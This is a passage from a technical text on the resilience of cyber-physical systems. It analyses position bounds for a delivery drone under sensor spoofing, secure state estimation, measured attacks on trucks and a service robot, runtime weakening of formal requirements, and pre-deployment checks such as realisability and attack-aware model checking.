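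The version with "always" in front also produced the pair (4, −4), even for a height limit that the quadcopter never broke. This pair comes from the last instant of the recording, when no time remains for the quadcopter to show that it keeps to the limit. A reader who saw only the score might mistake it for a failure.

In the other experiment, 30 simulated birds tried to fly as a flock for 500 seconds. During three periods of 50 seconds, the simulation randomly displaced 20 of them by up to 20 m. The birds had 30 seconds to re-form and then had to hold the formation for another 30. The scores for formation include one pair from each disturbance, and adding the limits back gives the actual times:

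| Measured from | Time to re-form | Time in formation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 130.4 s | 72.1 s | 47.8 s |
| 280.4 s | 49.0 s | 43.4 s |
| 402.9 s | 51.8 s | 45.3 s |

No recovery in the table was both faster and longer-lasting than another, because the slower ones lasted longer. All three missed the 30-second deadline, so Chen and colleagues are generous in concluding that the flock is resilient to repeated random disturbances. The durations also depend partly on the experiment's timing. The recovery in the top row ended at 250.3 seconds, just after the next round of displacements began, and the one in the bottom row ended when the recording did. An attacker would choose when to displace the birds, and would probably not push them in random directions.

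### A bound for the drone

A guarantee has to cover every flight the attack model allows, including those on which the attacker does something nobody has tried, whereas a score describes only a flight that has already happened.

The drone's original distance budget left 5 m for braking and camera errors. Suppose test flights now show that the camera's position estimate can be wrong by 3 m, and that the drone's estimated position can be up to 2 m from its route (the tracking error). Together, these errors use up the 5 m and leave nothing for braking.

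The designers therefore lower the alarm threshold from 10 m to 4 m. This causes no false alarms if an uncompromised satellite receiver is never more than 1 m off, because the two sources then differ by at most 3 + 1 = 4 m.

In nominal delivery the drone steers by the satellite position and uses the camera as a check. Let p be its true sideways position, s the satellite position and c the camera position, all measured from the route. As long as the alarm has not fired,

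|p| ≤ |s| + |s − c| + |c − p| ≤ 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 m

The drone keeps s within 2 m of the route, the alarm keeps s within 4 m of c, and c is within 3 m of the true position.

The 9 m limit does not depend on how long the attack lasts. An attacker might shift the false position by a centimetre a minute, so that no single step looks suspicious, but the drone still cannot get further than 9 m from its route without setting off the alarm. A detector that checked only for sudden jumps would not guarantee this limit.

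After the alarm, the drone's position estimate comes from the camera and starts within 3 m of the truth. As the drone descends, the camera sees less of the terrain, and the designers assume that the error grows by 0.2 m per second. After 60 seconds,

|p| ≤ 3 + (0.2 × 60) + 2 = 17 m

This is well inside the 30 m corridor. The robustness of □ (d ≤ 30) is at least 30 − 17 = 13 m on every flight that fits the assumptions.

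The 17 m figure applies once the drone is following the camera. During the one second allowed for the switch, it may still be following false positions. At 15 m/s, it could go from 9 m to 24 m off its route before it began to brake. If the flight controller limits sideways speed to 5 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², the switch adds 5 m and braking adds 2.5 m. The drone then stays within 16.5 m of its route during the transition, so the 17 m bound holds for the whole flight.

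The calculation also shows that the assumed growth rate of the camera error deserves the most testing. An extra metre of error at the start adds one metre to the bound, but an extra 0.1 m/s of growth adds six metres. The drone stays in its corridor only if the error grows no faster than about 0.41 m/s, so testers should measure this rate over the terrain where the drone will land.

### When the camera is the source under attack

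Every step of the derivation assumes that the camera's position estimate is nearly correct. If an attacker instead misleads the camera by laying printed terrain on the ground, and leaves the satellite signal alone, the drone steers by the correct satellite position before the alarm and stays within 1 + 2 = 3 m of its route. Once the camera and satellite positions differ by more than 4 m, the drone switches to the camera's false position, and its deviation is no longer bounded.

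Without the alarm, this attack would have had no effect, because the drone would have kept steering by satellite. The check limits the damage from a false satellite signal, but it also makes a false camera image dangerous.

Reversing the rule would make it fail in the opposite case. If the satellite position is 0 m from the route and the camera position is 12 m from it, either the drone is on its route and the camera position is wrong, or the drone is 12 m away and the satellite position is wrong. Each explanation needs just one corrupted source, so comparing two sources can reveal a conflict but not which source is corrupted.

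If the attacker can corrupt only one source, a third independent source would show whether the satellite position or the camera is wrong. If the third source puts the drone 1 m from the route, it supports the satellite position, so the camera must be wrong. A vehicle speed estimator developed at the University of Pennsylvania, described in a later section, also relies on redundant sensors.

### How many corrupted sensors are too many

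In control engineering, secure state estimation is the general problem of working out a machine's true state from sensor readings when an attacker has falsified some of them. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, show that this is impossible exactly when two different states are each consistent with the readings, assuming in each case that the attacker falsified no more sensors than it could control. The drone's conflicting sources are an example with two sensors.

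Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, turn this into a condition that engineers can check. Their model of the machine is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + a(t)

where x is the state, u the commands and y the readings from p sensors. The matrices A, B and C describe how the machine moves and what each sensor measures. The attacker adds a to the readings. For an uncompromised sensor this addition is zero, and for a compromised one it can be any number at all. At most s sensors are compromised.

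A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. For example, a drone that measures only its position can also work out its speed by comparing successive readings. By the theorem, the true state can be recovered if and only if the system remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

The number 2s comes from comparing two explanations of the same sensor readings. Each explanation treats at most s sensors as compromised, so together they treat at most 2s as compromised, and both treat the remaining sensors as correct. If the remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, both explanations give the same state. If they are not, the attacker can arrange readings that fit two different states equally well.

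Recovery requires at least one of the p sensors to remain after 2s are removed, where s is the number of compromised sensors. So p must be greater than 2s, which means that fewer than half of the sensors can be compromised. If the sensors are suitably redundant, a system with three can tolerate one compromised sensor, and a system with five can tolerate two.

This proviso is easy to overlook. Suppose a drone has five sensors, three measuring sideways position and two measuring height. One compromised sensor is far fewer than half, but the system still fails the test for s = 1 because removing both height sensors leaves the height unknown. An attacker who falsifies one height sensor creates the same unresolvable conflict as before, which the three position sensors cannot help resolve.

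The designers' idea of using motion sensors as a third source has a similar weakness. Motion sensors show how far the drone has moved but not where it started, so they cannot determine its position without the satellite receiver or the camera. They become useful if the drone stores its take-off point securely, and Fawzi and colleagues note that knowledge of the initial state could be added to the problem. Even then, small errors in measured motion accumulate, so the motion sensors become less reliable as the flight goes on.

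The theorem has further conditions:

- The machine behaves linearly, and the designers know its matrices. A drone does so only approximately, and least of all in sharp turns.
- Uncompromised sensors have no noise.
- The attacker controls the same set of sensors throughout the period of measurement, though it need not use all of them all the time.
- The designers know an upper limit on the number of compromised sensors.

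Fawzi and colleagues defend the assumption that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed by arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. This is reasonable for malware, but less so for an attacker who can point a radio or a bright light at one sensor after another. The upper limit on the number of attacked sensors is an attack model, and attack models are hard to validate. For example, if three sensors run the same flawed software, an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise all three.

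Noise rules out exact recovery, because an attacker can hide a small falsification among ordinary errors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) deals with this case and also relies on removing sensors. With noise, one can expect a bound like the drone's, where the position is never exact but the error has a limit.

Checking the condition can take a lot of computing because an engineer has to test every choice of 2s sensors, which means 38,760 choices for 20 sensors and s = 3. Finding the compromised sensors during operation requires a similar search, and *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) uses a logic solver for it.

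A better controller would not avoid the limit, because Fawzi and colleagues show that, in their model, the state can be estimated whenever some controller can stabilise the machine despite attacks on its sensors. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the condition to attackers who also falsify commands to motors or other actuators. The extended condition covers only estimation, so the motors still belong in the drone's trusted base.

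### Trucks under attack

The drone's bound comes from assumed figures, but researchers have also deliberately attacked machines and measured how much performance the machines lost. Weisman, Kott and colleagues (2023) did this with trucks in *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience*. They connected real electronic control units, the small computers that run a vehicle's parts, to a simulation of a truck driving through terrain.

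They used three kinds of attack:

- The fan attack keeps the engine's cooling fan running when it should switch off, which wastes engine power.
- The suspension attack makes the truck appear dangerously tilted. The truck responds by entering a "limp home" mode with fewer gears, so the attacker does the damage by triggering a degraded mode.
- The engine attack makes the main engine controller behave erratically. A backup controller takes over while the truck reinstalls the main controller's software. The backup runs the engine less efficiently because the researchers deliberately gave it a different design, so that one attack could not affect both.

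The experiment combined these attacks, and a baseline without an attack, with three trucks, five types of terrain and four cargo weights. The researchers ran each combination 30 times with small random variations in how the driver used the accelerator, for a total of 7,200 runs. Each attack run had a matching baseline run with the same variations, so any difference between the two came from the attack.

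Their resilience score, R, is what the truck accomplished under attack divided by what it accomplished in the baseline run. If functionality, such as fuel efficiency, is plotted over time, R is the ratio of the areas under the two curves. A value of 1 means the attack made no difference.

They also fitted a simple model to the curves. It treats an attack as a contest between malware and what they call "bonware", meaning every software or physical feature that helps the truck resist and recover:

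dF/dt = B (F_N − F) − M F

Here F is the current functionality, F_N is normal functionality, and M and B are the strengths of the malware and the bonware. If both strengths stay constant, functionality settles at B/(M + B) of its normal level.

On a long descent, the engine attack reduced an unloaded heavy truck's fuel efficiency to about 92% of normal, and efficiency recovered gradually afterwards. In the model, 92% means the bonware was about 11.5 times as strong as the malware. Weisman and colleagues attribute much of this strength to the physical machinery, since the engine of a heavy truck does not lose its performance as soon as a controller misbehaves.

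The resilience score, R, varied with the attack, terrain and cargo. For a medium truck under the suspension attack, R was high on a flat road and lower in hilly terrain, where heavier cargo reduced it further. The fan attack, by contrast, generally had more effect with lighter cargo, because the fan then wasted a larger share of the engine's power output. Weisman and colleagues conclude that resilience should be measured for a defined set of attacks and uses.

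The results are orderly and mostly match what a mechanic would expect, which suggests that R measures something real. They are better evidence about fuel efficiency than about safety because of how the researchers smoothed the curves before analysing them. They used a running median over 72 seconds to remove the fan's normal on-and-off cycle, and this hides almost any disturbance shorter than 36 seconds. The loss does little harm to conclusions about fuel efficiency, but it matters for safety because a truck can leave the road in far less time.

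### Three tests for a robot under attack

A measured score arrives after the attack, whereas a robot has to decide during the attack whether to carry on. Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, tested software for this decision on a simulated PR2, a wheeled service robot with two arms. The software begins with a list of compromised parts and evaluates three predicates, which are statements that are either true or false:

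- Tolerable disruption (δ) is true if the current task and goals do not strictly require any of the compromised parts.
- Tolerable degradation (γ) is true if a performance score stays at or above a threshold. The threshold is stricter if a required part is compromised.
- Mitigation feasibility (μ) is true if the robot can repair enough of the compromised parts to make both of the other predicates true.

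The robot counts as resilient if δ and γ are both true, or if μ is true. Otherwise it must halt or move to a safe state.

The performance score is e^−(ak + bm), where k is the number of compromised parts that the task requires and m is the number of other compromised parts. The designers choose the penalties a and b. If b is 0.2 and an attacker stops both arms while the robot is only driving, the score is e^−0.4, or about 0.67. This is below the researchers' threshold of 0.72, so the degradation is intolerable even though the robot can still drive.

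The eight scenarios cover the possible combinations:

| Scenario | Parts attacked | δ | γ | Repair possible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both arms, small penalty | true | true | not needed | finished |
| 2a | Both arms, larger penalty | true | false | no | halted |
| 2b | Both arms, larger penalty | true | false, then true | yes | finished |
| 3a | Left wheels | false | true | no | halted |
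| 3b | Wheels, arms and grippers | false, then true | true | yes | reports conflict |
| 3c | Left wheels, mild penalty | false | true | no | halted |
| 4a | Left wheels, then left arm | false | false | no | halted |
| 4b | Left wheels, then left arm | false, then true | false, then true | yes | finished |

In scenario 2b, repairing one arm raised the score from about 0.67 to 0.81, and the robot completed its task. In scenario 3c, the score was 0.86, above the threshold of 0.8, but the robot halted because it could not repair wheels that the task required. In scenario 4b, the robot repaired the wheels and finished 1.8 seconds late.

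Imrell and colleagues conclude that their software behaves as the definitions require, but their paper has some inconsistencies. The overview lists scenario 3b as halted, but the text reports that the robot finished. In scenario 3a, the listed penalty of 0.4 for the wheels gives a score of 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.99, so γ should have been false.

The larger limitation is that the software always received a correct list of compromised parts. To separate the decision logic from the quality of detection, the researchers set the detection thresholds to zero, so every attacked part went on the list. They chose the other thresholds by hand, repairs always worked, and the attacker could not tamper with the detector or the decision software. Imrell and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and consider perfect detection the most pressing one to remove. The drone shows why,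 because when two position sources conflict, no software can produce a correct list from their readings alone.

### What a single score hides

Suppose two drones are each measured over ten minutes. One flies at 90% of its normal speed throughout. The other flies normally for nine minutes, then loses all power and falls into a street. Both score R = 0.9 because the areas under their curves are equal.

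Weisman and colleagues recognise that such a score gives little information about what happened during an attack, which is one reason they also estimate M and B. They also assume that functionality never drops below zero, so their model leaves out attacks that turn a machine against its own purpose. For the drone, these attacks matter most, because even a thousand punctual deliveries do not make up for one flight into the neighbouring flight path.

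The robot's performance score can hide a similar difference. The score is 0.67 both when two arms with a penalty of 0.2 each have stopped and when one set of wheels with a penalty of 0.4 has stopped. A robot that has to drive somewhere can do so only in the first case, so a separate test for required parts is needed to distinguish the two. The score also depends on how many parts are compromised rather than on measured performance, so a wheel that runs slightly slow counts the same as one that has stopped.

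Averages over several attacks are misleading for another reason. If a truck scores 0.98, 0.97 and 0.60 against three attacks, its average is 0.85. This would be a fair summary if the attacks occurred at random and equally often, but an attacker who knows the scores will choose the attack that produces 0.60. A buyer should therefore ask for the lowest score as well as the average, and for a list of the attacks tested.

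Even recovery and durability scores together leave out distance. A drone that is 11 m from its route for 15 seconds can get the same scores as one that is 29 m away for 15 seconds, although the second nearly left the corridor. The delivery company would do better to state its limits separately: at most 17 m from the route, at most 60 seconds from the switch to landing, and a maximum share of parcels delivered late or not at all. It must also state that the distance limit holds against any false satellite signal but not against a false camera image.

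## Weakening requirements when no prepared mode fits

The drone's transition table prescribes a response to every situation, but that response may be a poor one. Suppose false satellite signals have forced the drone into degraded navigation, and a street market fills every landing site it can reach within 60 seconds. The nearest clear site is 72 seconds away, so the drone must either land among the stalls or miss its 60-second deadline.

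Missing the deadline is better. By the bound from the previous section, the drone's distance from its route is at most 5 m plus 0.2 m for every second of camera navigation, or 19.4 m after 72 seconds. That is still inside the corridor, so the best response is to extend the deadline by 12 seconds and change nothing else.

Weakening a requirement means replacing it with one that accepts every trace the original accepted and some others. Software can search for the smallest sufficient weakening while the system runs, or engineers can search for it afterwards.

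### Requirements that state their own flexibility

*RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) introduced a language for specifying how far a system may depart from its requirements. Its users separate the requirements that must always hold from those the system may satisfy only partly, and mark the flexible ones with phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE. The drone's designers could write that it SHALL stay in its corridor, and that it SHALL land AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE after entering degraded navigation.

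RELAX defines these phrases with fuzzy logic, in which a requirement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Landing after 60 seconds might count as 1, after 90 seconds as 0.5 and after 120 seconds as 0. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) explains that a curve of these values measures how far the system departs from the ideal.

Someone still has to define the curve. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) objects that designers could read "as soon as possible" as two minutes or four hours, and that the people who asked for the system might not accept their choice. It also argues against separating critical from noncritical requirements, because all requirements should have equal status. The second objection is less convincing for a system under attack. If avoiding a late parcel and avoiding a flight over bystanders have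 equal status, the drone has no basis for choosing which requirement to risk violating.

### Relaxing numbers while the system runs

*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) replaces the vague phrases with numerical limits. Its example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. When visibility drops below 20 m, the vehicle must come within 10 m of the pipeline in the next 5 seconds. It must also keep its thrust above 100 newtons.

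The method works on requirements in signal temporal logic and goes through these steps:

1. The designers choose which constants may change. A constant can be a threshold, such as 100 N, or a time bound, such as 5 seconds.
2. They set a range for each. The "optimal requirement" is the strictest version worth having, and the "minimal requirement" is the weakest version anyone will accept. For the underwater vehicle, the deadline may stretch from 5 to 15 seconds and the thrust limit may fall from 100 to 50 N.
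3. A detector watches for events that call for weakening, such as a thruster failure.
4. When one occurs, a solver searches for new constants and a sequence of commands together. The commands must satisfy the new requirement in a prediction of the vehicle's next few movements, and the constants must stay within their ranges. Among all such combinations, the solver picks the one that weakens the requirement least.
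5. When the detector reports an improvement, such as clearer water, the solver runs again and looks for the strictest requirement that the vehicle can now meet.

The size of a weakening is the robustness of the weakened requirement minus that of the original, measured on the same predicted trace. Suppose the predicted thrust is 110 N now and 80 N a second later. The requirement to stay above 100 N then has a robustness of −20 N. Lowering the limit to 70 N raises the robustness to 10 N, so the weakening has size 30 N. A limit just under 80 N would also be enough, and the solver would select it over 70 N because the weakening is smaller, just over 20 N. The solver also chooses the commands, so it might reduce the weakening further by switching on another thruster.

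Extending a deadline works the same way. If the vehicle would be 14 m from the pipeline after 5 seconds and 9 m after 8 seconds, extending the deadline to 8 seconds raises the robustness from −4 m to 1 m. The size of the weakening is 5 m, even though the designers relaxed a time.

The solver uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method for problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method requires a simple model of how the vehicle moves, which predicts a single future for each sequence of commands. The solver finds commands that work if that prediction is right, but does not ensure that they work whatever an attacker does next.

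In principle, the vehicle should weaken a requirement whenever the environment could behave in a way that no sequence of commands can handle. Checking this continuously would take too long, so the prototype waits for events that the designers listed in advance. An unlisted event therefore doesn't cause it to weaken a requirement, even if the solver could have handled the event.

#### What the underwater trials measured

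Chu and Garlan ran 100 simulated missions with random thruster failures and changes in visibility. They compared their method with TOMASys, a framework that responds to each problem with an action fixed at design time.

| | Adjustable requirements | Fixed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of pipeline inspected | 86.10 m | 49.63 m |
| Standard deviation | 36.68 m | 23.30 m |

With the new method, the vehicle inspected nearly three quarters more pipeline on average than with TOMASys, though its results varied more from mission to mission. It also had higher total robustness, measured against the minimal requirements. The new method both adjusts the requirements and uses a model to plan actions, while TOMASys does neither. The experiment had no version that planned actions but kept its requirements fixed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from weakening. I suspect planning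 accounts for a good part of it, since the fixed response to lost visual contact was simply to dive several metres.

The search added an average of 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, which had a limit of 0.5 seconds. The researchers noticed no disruption, but the average doesn't rule out cycles that exceeded the limit. The solver failed to find a solution in fewer than 2% of adaptation cycles. Chu and Garlan say the method does not suit hard safety requirements such as collision avoidance, because those are non-negotiable.

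### Repairing the logic after a violation

Changing a number is not always enough. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the logical structure of a specification instead, using the restricted GR(1) form. Their main example is the arbiter from earlier whose shared connection, or bus, somebody locks. Its specification has four guarantees:

- If the first device requests the bus, it eventually gets access.
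- If the second device requests the bus, it eventually gets access.
- While the bus is locked, neither device has access.
- The two devices never have access at the same time.

Engineers cannot simply drop the assumption that nobody ever locks the bus. If somebody locked it forever while a device was waiting, no controller could keep all four guarantees.

After a lock, an earlier repair method by Buckworth and colleagues (2023) deletes the assumption, along with the guarantee that neither device has access while the bus is locked. A controller can satisfy the remaining requirements, but it may now ignore the lock completely, even though the bus was presumably locked for a reason.

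A better repair changes "the bus is always unlocked" (□ unlocked) to "the bus is unlocked again and again" (□◇ unlocked). All four guarantees can then stay. When the bus is locked, the arbiter makes both devices wait. The next time the bus is unlocked, the arbiter serves one device, and the time after that it serves the other. This works because the guarantees only require access "eventually". If they required access within two seconds, a three-second lock would still make them impossible to meet.

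#### How the search works

Georgescu and colleagues start with a trace that violated an assumption and weaken that assumption until it accepts the trace. Their software can edit a rule of the form "whenever P, then Q" in three ways:

- Add a condition, so that the rule applies less often: "whenever P and R, then Q".
- Add an alternative response: "whenever P, then Q or R".
- Replace an immediate response with an eventual one, as in the arbiter.

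A synthesis tool then checks whether some controller can satisfy the result. If so, the guarantees stay as they are. If not, the tool produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force the system to break a guarantee. The software extracts a short example of such a violation from the counter-strategy and weakens the guarantees until they permit it. It then repeats the process along every promising branch. The search always ends, because a specification with finitely many yes-or-no variables has only finitely many weaker versions, but in the worst case no guarantees remain.

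### Choosing among repairs

A search like this usually finds many repairs, so Georgescu and colleagues define a preference order. If two repairs have equivalent assumptions, they prefer the one with stronger guarantees, since it keeps more of the original behaviour. If the guarantees are equivalent, they prefer the repair with stronger assumptions. They also prefer a repair that is stronger in both. If each repair keeps a guarantee that the other gives up, the order doesn't rank them, and a person who knows the application should choose.

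The preference for stronger assumptions is surprising, because engineers usually want weak ones so that a controller works in more conditions. The paper's reason is that a stronger assumption leaves more options for handling the next violation. Suppose engineers could weaken an assumption in direction B or direction C, and either change is compatible with all the guarantees, but both together are not. The first violation fits both directions, and the engineers choose B. If the second violation fits only C, the assumption must now allow both B and C, and the engineers must drop a guarantee. If the engineers had first weakened the assumption only enough to allow the violation they had seen, they could have chosen C later and kept every guarantee.

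This is sensible when violations are accidental and few, but an attacker can look for behavior that the repaired assumption still excludes. In the arbiter example, the algorithm returned "unlocked again and again" together with a second assumption, that neither device requests the bus while it is locked. Neither had done so in the recorded trace. If a device makes a request during the next lock, it violates the second assumption and the guarantees lapse again. That assumption isn't needed to keep the four guarantees, so under attack it would be better to leave it out.

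### Five small systems

The researchers compared their search with a simpler method that only deletes rules, removing the violated assumptions and then as few guarantees as possible. The table gives the total number of candidates the search examined, both satisfiable and unsatisfiable.

| System | Unexpected event | Guarantees lost by deleting rules | Guarantees lost by the search | Candidates examined |
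|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | The bus is locked | 1 of 4 | None | 831 |
| Lift | All three call buttons are on | None | None | 21 |
| Mine pump | High water and methane occur together | 1 of 3 | One weakened | 4,571 |
| One traffic light | A car stays put at a green light | 1 of 2 | None | 12 |
| Two traffic lights | Waiting cars leave on red | None | None | 21 |

The search did better by the preference order in all five cases, keeping stronger assumptions even where both methods kept every guarantee. But these systems are tiny, and the search still examined 4,571 candidates for the mine pump, which has only three yes-or-no variables. Georgescu and colleagues report no running times in seconds, but they say the search takes too long to use during operation. They suggest predicting failures and preparing repairs in advance. The search would then help designers add rungs to a ladder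 of contracts, but only for failures that somebody had predicted.

#### The mine pump

In the mine pump specification, the pump must be on at the moment after the water is high and off at the moment after methane appears, because a running pump could cause an explosion. The specification originally assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, deleting one guarantee leaves a choice between a pump that always runs and one that never runs. As Georgescu and colleagues point out, logic alone cannot settle this choice, but anyone who knows about the explosion risk would keep the methane rule.

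The paper lists this system's guarantees as unchanged after the search, but the published formulas weaken the methane rule. After methane appears, the pump may run at the next moment if both methane and high water are present at that moment. The weakened assumption is that methane and high water never occur together while the pump is running.

A serious problem with these formulas is that the controller can satisfy them only by starting the pump as soon as both dangers appear. If it keeps the pump off, the water rule requires the pump to run at the next moment, but the methane rule forbids this if either danger has cleared, so the controller could not obey both. Starting the pump immediately makes the assumption false, and the specification then requires nothing further of the controller. In a real mine, this could cause the explosion that the methane rule was meant to prevent.

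The paper counts this result as a success, partly because the search returned only one repair, so no stakeholder had to choose between several. A stakeholder who had watched a simulation of the pump would probably have rejected that repair.

### When an attacker wants the requirement weakened

Chu and Garlan list malicious attacks among the dangers a system may face, but their trials included only random faults. Georgescu and colleagues do not consider an attacker. So neither paper shows what happens when an attacker exploits the weakening of requirements.

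An attacker could influence how far the requirement is weakened. Suppose the drone may extend its landing deadline to as much as 90 seconds. Somebody who blocks the nearer landing sites can then keep it in the air for 90 seconds on every flight, even though the solver still finds the smallest extension that works. The designers should therefore base their safety calculation on the minimal requirement, which here is to land within 90 seconds. After that time the drone could be 5 + (0.2 × 90) = 23 m from its route, which leaves a margin of 7 m instead of 13 m.

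Restoring a requirement can also be dangerous. If an attacker causes the underwater vehicle to wrongly detect that the water has cleared, its deadline may shrink from 15 seconds to 5, and it may dive fast in very poor visibility.

Repairs to a GR(1) specification also accumulate, because the algorithm has no step for undoing them once the danger has passed. Each repair must allow the latest violation, so an attacker who can cause one violation after another might weaken the specification one guarantee at a time.

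The search treats the recorded trace as fact, so a forged reading can change the specification as much as a real event can, even if no violation occurred. In the mine, a false high-water reading during a real gas leak would produce the same trace that led to the weaker methane rule.

To guard against this, engineers can separate assumptions about the world from assumptions about sensors. If a drone's satellite position jumps 40 m in a tenth of a second, the drone has not actually moved 40 m. The specification should therefore drop the assumption that the receiver reports correctly, as the second rung of the ladder already does. It should keep its assumption about how fast the drone can move, because weakening that would allow the attacker's false position to count as real movement.

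Search time also matters, because at 15 m/s the drone covers about 5 m in the 0.35 seconds that the underwater vehicle's search added on average. An attacker might also look for situations where the solver takes longest or finds nothing. The drone therefore needs a prepared mode to follow while the search runs, and a limit on how long it waits for an answer.

### Limits on what may give way

The simplest defence is to forbid weakening certain requirements. The drone's designers could let the landing deadline vary between 60 and 90 seconds but fix the corridor at 30 m. If the solver finds no solution within these limits, the drone lands immediately. The minimal requirements in the underwater trials were limits of this kind, so this defence has been partly tested, but only against random faults and only for requirements that could be weakened.

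A fixed guarantee still offers little protection if it depends on an assumption that can fail. In the mine, forbidding changes to the methane rule would not be enough if the controller could escape the rule by breaking an assumption. The rule has to apply whatever the environment does, which is possible here because the controller can always switch the pump off. The drone's corridor rule cannot be unconditional, since it depends on at least one correct source of position. The designers should keep that assumption fixed too, so that no repair can add to it.

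A priority order determines which guarantees the search gives up first. For the drone, it might give up punctual delivery, then delivery altogether, then the landing deadline. Georgescu and colleagues propose priorities or weights as future work but have not tested them. They also doubt that the people responsible for a large industrial system know it in enough detail to rank all its guarantees, and suggest deriving the ranking from broader principles such as the law and the manufacturer's priorities. An attacker who learns the order will know which guarantee fails first, which is acceptable if that guarantee is punctual delivery.

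The remaining defence is to have a person approve each weakening. Georgescu and colleagues leave the choice to a stakeholder when logic cannot rank two repairs, but all five of their examples ended with a single repair, so they never tested this step. The mine pump example suggests that a person should review the repair even when there is only one. The reviewer needs to see example traces that the new specification allows, including the worst ones, because a pump running in methane is much easier to notice in a trace than in a formula.

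Approval would be hard to arrange during a flight. With 72 seconds to the nearest clear landing site, an operator has little time to judge whether the market is real, and an attack on the whole fleet could produce 200 approval requests at once. Approval is more practical between flights, because a technician already has to release the drone after an emergency landing, and an engineer could review any proposed repair to the specification before that release. Until then, the old specification stays in force.

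## Checking a specification before deployment

The repaired mine pump specification was realisable, but a controller could satisfy it only by starting the pump when methane was present. Engineers can check several properties besides realisability before deployment, and each check catches mistakes that the others miss.

### Contradictions and impossible demands

Suppose the drone's designers add a landing deadline for battery faults. Three lines of their specification now read:

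□ (sinking speed ≤ 3 m/s)

□ (battery fault → ◇[0,15] landed)

◇ (height = 60 m)

A specification is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of it. A solver, a program that searches for values that make formulas true, easily finds one here. In that trace, the drone climbs to 60 m, delivers its parcel and comes home without a battery fault. If somebody added "always stay below 50 m", no trace would satisfy all four lines, and the solver would report a contradiction.

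Consistency is a weak test because the solver chooses the events as well as the drone's response to them. It can avoid the difficult requirement by choosing a flight on which the battery works. A realisability check instead uses the game described earlier for GR(1), in which the environment chooses the events. Each second, the environment chooses whether the battery fails, and the controller chooses whether to climb, hover or sink. The environment wins if the drone violates a requirement.

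In this game, the environment can wait until the drone reaches 60 m and then make the battery fail. Fifteen seconds later the drone has descended at most 45 m, so it is still at least 15 m up. A controller that never climbs to 60 m violates the third line instead, so the specification is not realisable, although it is consistent.

A tool can find this out by working backwards from the positions in which the drone has lost. A drone still in the air with no time left has lost. With one second left, it has lost if it is above 3 m, with two seconds if it is above 6 m, and with fifteen if it is above 45 m. Since the battery can fail at any moment, a drone above 45 m has lost even while its battery works.

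*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) gives the general rule for building the lost set. A position joins the set if the environment moves next and at least one of its moves leads into the set, or if the controller moves next and all of its moves do. Once no more positions can join, those left outside form the winning region. In a finite game of this kind, exactly one side has a winning strategy from each position, so a negative answer proves that no controller can meet the specification.

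The calculation also suggests repairs. The drone could cruise at 45 m, or the designers could allow 20 seconds for the landing.

### Requirements that never apply

The designers could also make the specification realisable by assuming that the battery never fails. This third repair is easier than the first two but worse, because it makes the battery requirement vacuous, meaning that the requirement holds only because its condition never arises.

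A model can satisfy a requirement simply because the condition that triggers the response never occurs. To detect this, an engineer can replace the response with "false", as in □ (battery fault → false). If the model still satisfies the requirement, no battery fault ever occurs in it. The same test catches unit errors. If the navigation software reports the disagreement between the position sources in kilometres, the condition "disagreement greater than 10" will never be true in a city, and the drone will never switch to degraded navigation, even though every other check of that requirement would still pass.

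Engineers need to include the attacker in the model when they run this test. Without an attacker, both position sources are correct and never disagree enough to set off the alarm, so every requirement about false positions looks vacuous.

### Letting one component do anything

A model checker is a program that searches the traces a model can produce for one that violates a requirement. To check a design under attack, an engineer replaces the suspect component with one that may output any value at any time, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and has the checker search for a trace that breaks the invariant.

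If the engineer replaces the drone's satellite receiver in this way, the search should find nothing, because the earlier bound keeps the drone within 17 m of its route whatever the receiver reports. If the engineer replaces the camera, the checker could return the camera attack described earlier as a trace:

1. Both sources report the drone's true position, on its route.
2. The camera's reported position jumps 12 m to the left, which sets off the alarm.
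3. The drone switches to the camera and steers right to correct an error that does not exist.
4. The camera keeps reporting a position on the left, and the drone leaves its corridor on the right.

Larraz, Lorch and colleagues (2023) automate this method in *CRV*. Their Cyber Resiliency Verifier (CRV) checks a system's behaviour as part of a larger design tool called VERDICT. A designer describes the components and connections, writes contracts for components and marks those that an attacker might control. CRV then inserts an artificial attacker after each output of a marked component.

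The standard attacker can replace a component's output with any value of the correct type. A weaker attacker can replace it only with values that the component sent earlier, which models a connection where the attacker can record messages but not forge them. Both can also stop the component from sending any output. One search therefore covers every attack with these effects.

#### Seven requirements for a delivery drone

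Larraz and colleagues tried CRV on a model of a hypothetical drone that carries parcels from a van. The model had about 1,800 lines and seven requirements. Five concerned correct initialisation and the confirmation the drone needs before delivering a valuable parcel. Under the other two, the drone may release a parcel only for the most recent destination it received, and never at an off-limits location.

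| Requirements | Without an attacker | With vulnerable parts | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation and confirmation (5) | Proved in 9 s | Attacks on all five found in under 5 s | Proved in 20 s |
| Destination and off-limits areas (2) | Proved in 8 s | An attack on each found in 3 s | Proved together in 168 s |

The designer first checks the specification without an attacker, to be able to tell an attack from an ordinary design fault. Here, CRV's first result showed that the drone could deliver to an off-limits location with no attacker on board, because the van had supplied that location. The designers then added the assumption that the van never supplies an off-limits location.

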